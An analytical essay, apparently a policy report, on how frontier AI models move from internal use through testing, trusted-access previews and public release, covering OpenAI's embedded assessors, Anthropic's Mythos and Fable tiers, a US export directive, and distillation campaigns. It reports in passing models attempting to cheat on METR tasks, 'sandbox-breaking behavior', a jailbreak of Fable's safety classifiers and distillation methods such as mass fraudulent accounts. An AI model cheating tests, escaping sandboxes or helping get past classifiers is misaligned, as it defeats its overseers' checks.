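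Some visits are much shorter. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI gave two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit two days on site, and two further invitations brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The three testers had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. A short visit limits what testers can find at least as much as what they can take away.

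### The agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November give each of its four assessors a different kind of access, mostly narrower than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

Apollo Research will study whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions, and whether its safeguards would catch them. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR can sample checkpoints and read training and monitoring records from that run. Transluce will spend six weeks looking for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs late in training, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens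 AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none of the groups can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Zvi Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

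Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also said that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI had fired them ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the firings could make the remaining staff more cautious about what they tell assessors, whatever the agreements allow.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Those are fair points in defence of a pilot, but the access still isn't employee-like, because ordinary employees can talk to their colleagues without telling the company first.

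Meeting the critics' demands would also increase what could leak. An outsider would probably pick up methods fastest from Slack and informal conversation, which are also good places to find problems that nobody thought to mention. According to Mother Jones, METR wrote in October that independent experiments would ideally come with access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to an employee's. A developer that worries about speeding up its rivals therefore has a real reason to hesitate, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is acting on that worry or trying to avoid embarrassment.

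### When the tester is a government

The main American testing body is a center at the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. OpenAI signed voluntary agreements on research, testing and evaluation with the American and British institutes in August 2024. The company says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it was among the first to have agreements with both.

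The center has also begun developing its own tests. It worked with Scale AI to produce DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. The government chose the subject, and the questions are secret so that developers cannot train models on them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they had recognised that a question was open to misuse.

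In September 2026, the order in which governments test models became a diplomatic matter. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) attributes this to a Politico report based on unnamed sources, and neither company had confirmed it when Kelly published. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies".

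Once the models were on sale, the British institute could presumably use them like any other customer, but it would not have had access to them before launch or to any version without safeguards. The request did not change who could buy the models, but it suggests that the American government sees some value in learning about them before others do.

A government tester may also be a user. Suppose a state institute tests whether a model can break into a common type of server, and it can. The government now knows about a weakness before most of the world does. It can repair its own servers, warn companies, or pass the method to an intelligence agency. In the last case, the test has served as an attack tool, even if everyone involved called it an evaluation.

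On the other hand, most test questions are artificial, and their answers are used only for scoring. DualChem tests what a model knows about chemistry and when it refuses to answer, but doesn't use the model to make anything. A standards body also has no obvious way to turn a score into a weapon or a product. Learning that a model is good at chemistry may change a government's plans, but the government could learn that from a newspaper without using the model.

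The two views are compatible if the distinction between testing and use depends on what happens to the output. An institute is a tester when it uses the model's answers only to judge the model, but the government becomes a user once somebody in it acts on those answers, for instance by patching or attacking the server. An outsider could rarely tell which had happened, because both begin with the same request to the same model.

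### Whether testing should count as an advance

One argument for exempting testers from a promise of restraint is that they don't build products with the model, and their contracts usually forbid using its outputs for anything but the test, which rules out training a rival. Testing also does little to raise the best capability that exists, because the developer has already trained the model. If the developer waits for the results before launch, testing may even delay other outsiders' access to that capability.

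There is also a practical reason not to treat the first outside test as a breach of a promise not to advance the frontier. If it were a breach, the easiest way for the developer to keep the promise would be to show the model to nobody. Staff could still use the model to build its successor, as the previous section described, but nobody outside would be able to notice a problem or check the developer's claims.

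However, rivals can learn from a published score what is achievable, though some scores are more informative than others. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if the model's attempts to cheat counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust, and a competitor could hardly have planned its research around them. A published score matters more when the model stays restricted, as Mythos Preview did, because most rivals can't buy access and measure the model themselves.

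Another objection is that testers sometimes do more than test. Goodfire is to debug OpenAI's training runs, which Zvi Mowshowitz says looks a lot like contract work. The stated aim is better alignment, but fixing faults in a training run may well make the model more capable too. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but according to its *Featured Research*, companies have provided access and tokens (the units in which developers meter use) for its "evaluations, research, and engineering". If METR used an unreleased model for any of that engineering, it was using the model as an early customer would, but without paying.

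An exemption would also invite abuse. A developer could call its fifty customers "testers", ask each for a short report, and let them use the model as they pleased. Microsoft could have called everyone on the Bing waiting list a tester too. So the exemption should depend on what people may do with the model, whatever the developer calls them. With that condition, the case for exempting testing seems stronger to me, since the leaks are mostly preventable and the loss of scrutiny would be unavoidable without an exemption.

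### Terms that would keep testing harmless

The most important term is that testers should use the model and its outputs only to examine the model, as OpenAI's contracts already require. The published excerpts don't separately ban training other models on the outputs. The general limit would cover that, but an explicit ban and a deadline for deleting the outputs would be easier to enforce. A group that also helps improve the model, as Goodfire will, should count as a contractor for that part of its work, which the exemption would then not cover.

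Other terms cover the testers themselves. Somebody who has spent four months inside one developer could take a job at another the following week. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols, which presumably address this. Groups that work with several developers need a further rule, because a company that learns it has fallen behind has a reason to speed up. After the spring exercise, METR had seen the best internal models of four competitors, so it may have had a better idea of who was ahead than any of them. METR says it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and a contract could require the same.

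Technology can replace some of the trust between developer and tester. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can prove which program it is running. After both sides approved the code, the encrypted test questions and encrypted weights went into the enclave. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers, and it gave Google a confidential report. This method protects the weights and keeps the questions secret. It would suit a fixed list of questions, but it would not help an assessor who needs to read training code or interview an engineer.

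Publication terms are harder to settle, because the public needs the testers' conclusions but rivals would like the details behind them. A contract could delay the release of capability scores until the model is on general sale, except for urgent dangers, and let the developer remove technical methods at any time. It should also let testers say that something is missing. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Apollo's agreement is better on this point, because Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

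## Is a model released when only selected customers can use it?

Customers in a limited preview, unlike testers, use the model for their own work, such as securing a bank's software or rewriting a payment company's code. The general public still can't use the model, and developers normally use the word "release" only for when the public gets access.

A model's release date became hard to identify in 2026, because developers widened access in small steps and sold versions of the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos line went through most of the possible arrangements in seven months.

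### Claude Mythos from April to November 2026

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which let organisations responsible for important software use Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws before attackers did. Fortune (2026) had reported the model's existence in March after a data leak. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven organisations besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

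Anthropic offered the group up to $100 million in usage credits, or roughly $2 million each if shared evenly. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so the preview, like the Bing preview of GPT-4, began before the public knew about it.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon compete with Anthropic in developing models, yet they were among the first outsiders to use its strongest one, Mythos Preview. They were also to supply it to participants through their cloud services. Anthropic gave them access for defensive security work, and nothing in its announcement suggests that they used the model to build AI. Even so, the preview can't be justified as a way to keep the model from competitors.

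Anthropic said at the time that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, though it hoped to offer models of the same class widely once it had better safeguards. On 2 June, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably come to need such capabilities.

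In the same post, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general access. One week later, on 9 June, it launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and declared the model's safeguards robust enough. A week is very little time to build such safeguards, and Anthropic later said that it had tested Fable's with the American government, the UK institute and others in the weeks before the launch. The earlier post therefore probably made the safeguards sound further off than they were. Fortune points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch. The filing gave the company a reason to want more customers, but that doesn't show that it affected the decision to launch.

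Partners with access to Mythos Preview could upgrade on the same day to Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Both models cost less than half as much as the preview, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Three days later, a government order took both offline until the end of the month.

On 21 August Anthropic opened a less direct way to use Mythos 5. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the model now ran inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests patches. Any company with a Claude Enterprise plan could use the product. Anthropic was also working with security firms to put Mythos 5 inside their products.

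Version 5.1 followed on 1 September, with Fable 5.1 on general sale and Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted organisations. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1* reports that organisations could qualify for Mythos through either a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program, and that Anthropic developed the second in coordination with the American government.

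In October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program, and so turned a limited preview into a trusted-access program. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes its three tiers:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Businesses, universities, nonprofits and government bodies can apply if they protect systems that they own or maintain, as can individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Anthropic expects many companies to qualify and aims to answer within a few days.
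- **Red Team Access** adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Some actions, such as deploying ransomware, remain blocked. A review can take a few weeks, and individuals can't apply.
- **Specialized Access** has the fewest blocks and is for a small group authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the American government. Existing Glasswing members moved here without a new review for the models they already used.

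Version 5.2 came out on 9 November. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Glasswing partners were due to pay in April.

### One model, two versions

Fable and Mythos have always shared the same weights. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) calls them "two configurations" of one model. They differ in their classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check user requests for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, an older and weaker model answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. At the June launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. For Mythos, Anthropic lifts the safeguards in the area for which it has vetted the user. Under the June terms, a vetted biologist would have had the biology restrictions removed but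 not the cybersecurity ones.

Most users rarely notice the classifiers. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions switched to the older model, and the company says Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos in the rest.

The scores for version 5.2 show the same pattern. They come from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which includes Opus 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, for comparison:

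| Test | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 49.1% | No separate score | 45.5% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9% | No separate score | 62.3% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 74.6% | 75.3% | 58.7% |
| CyScenarioBench (multistage cyber operations) | No score | 76.3% | 67.6% without safeguards |
| CVE Rediscovery (finding known software flaws) | No score | 89.6% | 81.3% without safeguards |
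| Protein binder design | No score | 85.1% | 82.6% without safeguards |

Anthropic gives a separate Mythos score only where Fable's safeguards intervene. The two versions should therefore perform alike in coding, office work and computer use. Terminal-Bench-Science is the only test with scores for both, and the safeguards lower Fable's score on it by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic publishes no Fable 5.2 score for cybersecurity or protein design, but its June tests of Fable 5 give some idea of what one would look like. When the company set Fable 5 to block flagged requests outright, the classifiers kept the model from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks.

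Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on ten CyScenarioBench challenges, with five attempts at each, under the safeguards it applies to different kinds of user. The safeguards for ordinary customers stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the model completed four attempts. Under Red Team Access, it met no blocks and completed 34, or 68%, which is almost exactly its score without safeguards. On this test, then, a Red Team customer gets practically all of the model's capability. Ten challenges are a small sample, but the difference between none and 34 is too large to be chance.

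Mythos's lead over other models in cybersecurity may be smaller than the table suggests. Mythos 5.2 is roughly on par with Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's other cyber evaluations, according to a footnote in the launch material cited in Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that in its own scans version 5.2 roughly doubled the vulnerability discovery figures of 5.1.

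Because the split depends on classifiers, the developer can move it without training anything. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If so, most of the requests they now let through are harmless. But the same kind of adjustment could also give the public a capability that had been blocked, in a model that had been on sale for months. A rule of restraint that applies only at launch would not cover this change, because no model would be launched.

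Anthropic treated AI research differently in version 5.2. During training, it limited the model's gains in certain skills, such as designing better language model architectures and optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips. The model performs about as well as Opus 5.5 on these skills. This limit applies to everyone who uses the model, including vetted customers and Anthropic's own staff, whereas a classifier can block some users and allow others.

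### Which version defines the public frontier

If "the public" means anyone who accepts the terms, Fable is generally the most capable public model wherever its safeguards don't intervene, which covers most of what people do with these models. One exception is AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, on which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scores 51.4%. In cybersecurity and parts of biology, Fable users get answers from an older Opus model, so another product may be the most capable one available to the public there.

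Mythos sets the frontier in cybersecurity if the frontier means the best capability available to at least one outsider, since a power company with Specialized Access is an outsider just as a student with a subscription is. The date the model advanced the frontier therefore depends on which users and which type of work are being considered. Chosen partners got a big improvement in security work by 7 April at the latest. The general public got a similar improvement in coding on 9 June but still doesn't have the one in security work, at least through direct use of the model.

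The nine weeks between those dates matter because Mythos Preview was more than a security model. Anthropic called it "general-purpose" and said it was good at finding flaws because it was good at writing and understanding code. Anthropic also reported that it had the highest scores of any model on a range of coding tests. About fifty organisations therefore had the best programming model available, on condition that they used it for defence.

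Anthropic's wording supports counting the model once. In the September system card, it says that the model "advances the frontier" in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving, referring to the shared model before describing the two configurations. Although Anthropic was advertising a product rather than interpreting a promise, a developer that uses those words will find it hard to argue later that a restricted version of the same model doesn't count.

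Counting only Fable as released works badly for judging the frontier, because the blocked areas are narrow and the two versions are equally good at unblocked work such as software engineering. A critic might still prefer that count, on the grounds that a model with half its dangerous uses blocked is a weaker model. It is a sensible way to estimate the harm the public could do.

### OpenAI and Google

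Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), published on the day of the Fable launch, reports that OpenAI already had a similar two-tier system. Through its Trusted Access for Cyber program, OpenAI vetted security researchers and organisations and gave them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards, for hunting bugs, studying malware and reverse engineering attacks. Everyone else could use the ordinary GPT-5.5.

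OpenAI relaxed the restrictions on a publicly available model for a small group, whereas Anthropic began with a small group and made a public version two months later. OpenAI's preview gives vetted users an advantage in only one field, not a general head start over other customers. By the summer, each company was selling one model at several levels of access, so the difference between them had mostly disappeared.

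OpenAI combined the two approaches with GPT-6 Astra. Its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) announced on 3 September that the model would go first to a limited set of organisations, then "over the coming days" to paying ChatGPT users and to developers through the API. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI planned to expand access in tiers through Daybreak, its program for cyber defenders, with less restrictive safeguards for those it approved.

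The first organisations therefore had a short head start, while the difference in cyber capability was meant to last. A rule that delayed general availability by a week would have changed the head start but not the difference in capability.

In November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, its counterpart to Mythos. Anthropic's score table lists it at 61% on CyScenarioBench and Mythos 5.2 at 76.3%, but according to a note, the two companies' scores are based on different tasks, so they can't be used to tell which model is better.

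Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September, Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer restricts access because it is worried about misuse, short of computing power, or still fixing faults.

Many previews have no safety purpose. Before Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic let some business customers try it and published their reactions in the launch announcement. The payments company Stripe used the model to change a 50-million-line codebase in one day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. The trading firm IMC ran its own tests of the model's trading analysis. Software companies have long run such previews to find faults and collect praise before a launch.

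Stripe used its preview for ordinary commercial engineering and benefited before its competitors could buy the same model. Judged by what outsiders can do, an early customer free to choose its own work is closer to having a released model than a Glasswing partner who may only look for security flaws. Such a preview seems more innocent than Glasswing because nobody has called the model too dangerous to sell, but a promise of restraint that covered only "safety previews" would leave this commercial access unregulated.

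### When the government has a say in the customer list

Axios described the two companies as gatekeepers who decide which defenders get the best tools. In June 2026 the American government became a gatekeeper too. An executive order that month introduced a voluntary review of up to 30 days for new frontier models. The government intervened more forcefully on 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5.

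At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an export control directive, a type of order governments normally use to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreigners. It ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department.

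Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised other developers to consider whether they needed a way to determine their users' nationality, which suggests that many lacked one. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

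The government cited national security, but according to Anthropic the letter gave no specific details. Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, the company it was restricting. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting past Fable's safeguards.

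Since Fable and Mythos are the same model, anyone who defeats Fable's classifiers gets some of what Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners. A universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of requests, would come close to giving everyone Mythos. Anthropic had found none before the launch, though it said the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. It also said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present.

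Anthropic objected that the evidence fell far short of this. The method it had seen was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. This turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could launch anything. The company said it supports a government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts.

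If Anthropic described the evidence correctly, the directive was out of proportion to it, and banning foreign nationals was an odd remedy for a flaw that Americans could exploit just as well. But the letter contained no details, so outsiders can't check Anthropic's account against it. The government may have had other information, or may have wanted time to examine a model whose availability had expanded from about 200 organisations to the whole world in a week.

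Because the directive sorted people by nationality, it also applied to people at different release stages at once: public customers, preview partners and part of the company's own staff. For 18 days it lowered the best capability that outsiders could use, which no developer's promise had done. This was possible only because the model ran on servers that Anthropic controlled; if the company had published the weights on 9 June, nobody could have recalled them.

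OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got similar but milder treatment. From 26 June only approved customers could use it, and the government had a say in the list. The public launch followed on 9 July. The 13-day wait was less than half the maximum in the executive order and probably did little to restrain the frontier, but during that time OpenAI wasn't choosing its customers alone.

The US government has kept a role since then, and Anthropic consults it on every applicant for Specialized Access. A developer can now point to official approval when critics say its preview is open to too many customers. That approval may be good evidence that the customers are trustworthy, but it has no bearing on whether the preview advances the frontier.

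### What separates a preview from a release

The number of customers is a poor guide to whether a model is still in preview, although people usually use the word to mean that few users have access. Access to the Mythos line grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months, and little else about the arrangement changed at that point. The organisations also differ enormously in size. Anthropic estimated that for most of the June partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so even a short list of customers can reach a large part of the economy. A rule that capped previews at fifty customers would also push developers to choose the largest ones.

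How customers get access is more informative than how many have it. Glasswing partners got access by invitation or, according to Axios, after two months of lobbying. Defense Access has published criteria, and Anthropic expects many applicants to meet them. Apart from the need to apply, this is nearly general availability for a company with a security team, but the model is still closed to a private person with no record in security research.

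Payment is an even less reliable way to separate the two. Glasswing partners started on free credits and were due to pay list prices afterwards, for the same model and the same work. If payment marked the boundary, the model would have been released to each partner on the day its credits ran out. Free use can also be a release, as with the public version of ChatGPT. Payment is evidence, though, that the developer has a commercial interest in giving more customers access. Axios observed that selective access lets the companies keep dangerous skills from the public while earning money from them.

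Limits on what customers may use the model for have more effect. A partner allowed only to search its own software for flaws can't use the model to write a new product or run a trading desk, and Anthropic requires customters to let it keep records of how they use Mythos so it can look for violations. But the permitted purpose tends to widen. By June, Glasswing partners were also using Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before release. Anthropic listed rebuilding old programs in safer programming languages among the possible defensive tasks. That is a legitimate security measure, but it is also ordinary software engineering of the sort Stripe did with Fable, so "defensive work" can cover a large share of what a software company does.

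The public gets the version of a model with the most safeguards, and each smaller group gets a version with fewer. Strong safeguards therefore suggest a wide release rather than a preview. A rule that treated a model as unreleased until its safeguards came off would count Fable as unreleased, even though Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

The most useful of these features seems to be whether customers may build products on the model, because that determines whether the customer list still limits who benefits. In April, the Glasswing partners were to secure their own systems and open-source software. From August, Anthropic was helping security firms put Mythos 5 into tools they sell. A hospital that buys such a tool doesn't go through Anthropic's vetting and can't prompt the model directly, but it can submit its code to the tool and get back a list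 of patches that Mythos wrote.

Anthropic defends this by arguing that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. That is a convincing argument about misuse, since a hospital employee cannot ask the tool for an attack, but a much weaker argument that the model remains unreleased. Claude Security closely resembles the imagined case in which OpenAI invites mathematicians to send in problems and returns the answers a week later, but it is a real product that any Claude Enterprise customer can buy. For the one task of finding and fixing flaws in their own code, those customers already have most of what Mythos can do.

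## By which routes does each stage speed up others' progress?

A frontier model can speed up AI development by several routes. Its developer can use it for research, earn money with it or attract investors. Rivals can copy its outputs, use it for their own research, hire the people who made it, steal it, or hurry to match it. Some of these routes open while only staff can use the model, and others stay almost closed until anyone can sign up. Some users benefit from a model without building better AI with it, such as a hospital that gets patches from Mythos through a security product.

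### The developer's own research

Staff can use a model for research as soon as it works well enough, so this route starts with internal use and continues through the later stages. The best evidence of the size of its effect is METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The effect reaches other developers when the successor model goes on sale. If internal use brings that date forward by two months, every other route also starts two months earlier for the successor.

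### Revenue and investment

Developers spend their revenue on the chips and staff they need for the next model. During internal use, a model costs money without bringing any in. A limited preview may not earn much either. Anthropic, for example, offered the first Mythos Preview customers up to $100 million in free use. This source of funding becomes fully available at public release, when anyone can pay to use the model.

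A developer can fund frontier research for a long time without selling its best model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Returns To The Ring As Anthropic's Cheaper AI Raises The Stakes* reports that in April Anthropic put its annual revenue run rate, which projects current sales over a year, at $30 billion. That was three times its previous level and more than OpenAI's figure of about $24 billion. The public couldn't buy Anthropic's strongest model at the time, so nearly all of this revenue must have come from weaker ones.

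Investors may react earlier than customers, because they can put money into a company based on an announcement or a private demonstration. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* asked whether calling a model the most dangerous had become a way of signalling that it was the most powerful. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI was selling a competing product, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By July, Anthropic's value on the private market had reached $1.09 trillion. The size of this effect during the preview is unknown, because that figure also reflected the fast-growing sales of Anthropic's other products.

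### Knowing that a capability is possible

A rival that learns a capability exists can spend money on building it with less fear of failure. Rivals can find out while the model is still in internal use, through a leak or published results such as OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts. They can learn more from testers' scores, and once a developer announces a preview, withholding the model from the public doesn't keep that knowledge from them. How much the knowledge helps depends on what rivals were already trying. The groups that rebuilt GPT-2 apparently needed little more than to know it could be done. But according to Big Technology, OpenAI already had a very large new base model, nicknamed Spud, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so OpenAI can't have learned much from the news that a larger model was worth building.

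### Distillation from outputs

A distiller sends a stronger model many prompts about a skill its own model lacks, then trains its model on the answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which produced the scores needed for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Distillers value such reasoning more than the answers.

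Anthropic published its first counts in February 2026 and gave figures for a larger campaign in a letter to American senators in June:

| Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Part of the total below |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Part of the total below |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Part of the total below |
| These three together | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
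| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |

The Alibaba figures come from a Reuters report on the letter, carried by The Standard as *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Alibaba had no comment, according to Eastland, in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*. All the counts are Anthropic's own, released while the company was asking the government to act against distillation. They measure how much text left Anthropic, not how much the rivals' models improved. OpenAI also complained to Congress in February. According to the passages of its letter in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, Chinese developers had gone beyond copying reasoning and were combining synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and a form of reinforcement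 learning.

The MiniMax case shows how quickly others can use this route once a model is generally available. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model.

Open sign-up helps a distiller because it can spread its requests across many accounts. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day, which looks like an ordinary busy user. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the distillers bought access from resellers with large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation prompts with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

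Fifty vetted customers would each have to make about 12,800 exchanges a day to collect as much. A big company running coding agents could make that many in normal use, so volume alone wouldn't reveal distillation. But the developer knows who all fifty customers are, has contracts with them and can look at what they ask, and a customer who loses access can't just sign up again under another name.

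Vetting doesn't fully prevent distillation. Anthropic lists security research programs, educational accounts and startup accounts among the pathways people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, so a trusted-access program for security researchers is an obvious target. Distillers can also buy conversations from third parties, in which case the account holder may be genuine. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers such purchases harder to stop than direct attacks.

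The whole Alibaba campaign took place while Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations, which suggests that the restriction protected the strongest model. Reuters doesn't name the models involved, but the fraudulent accounts presumably reached only the weaker public ones. Anthropic still said in its letter that distillation helped China reach Mythos-level capabilities faster, which is plausible if a rival can use a weaker Claude to catch up part of the way.

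A case from July is harder to judge. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop its model Kimi K3. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some experts doubted Fable could have been the main source, because the two launches were close together. The public could use Fable 5 for only two or three weeks in total before Moonshot unveiled K3, because of the government order in June. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes a pseudonymous commentator who claimed that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 in April or May. This claim is weak evidence, but even without it, Fable more likely improved a nearly finished model than supplied most of K3's ability.

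General availability may since have become less useful to distillers. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. The company limits how reasoning data can move between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and bills persistent abusers for blocked queries, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The classifier blocks fewer than one harmless request in a thousand. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts. If the estimated reduction is right, a campaign as big as Alibaba's would now yield as much data as 0.3 to 2.9 million exchanges did before, which is still more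 than DeepSeek collected in the campaign Anthropic reported in February.

### Departing staff, theft and unauthorised access

Researchers who leave a company know which of its experiments worked and which failed, and they can use some of that knowledge in their next job even if they take no documents. Competitors can benefit this way before anyone outside the company uses the model. Releasing the model adds little to this effect, because customers never see the methods that a departing researcher remembers. The effect is difficult to measure from outside, since neither the old employer nor the new one has much reason to disclose which ideas the researcher brought along.

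Unauthorised use is easier to document. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor, had accessed Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes how the group guessed the model's online location from the naming format of Anthropic's earlier models. They had learned that format from a data breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that also handles data for AI developers.

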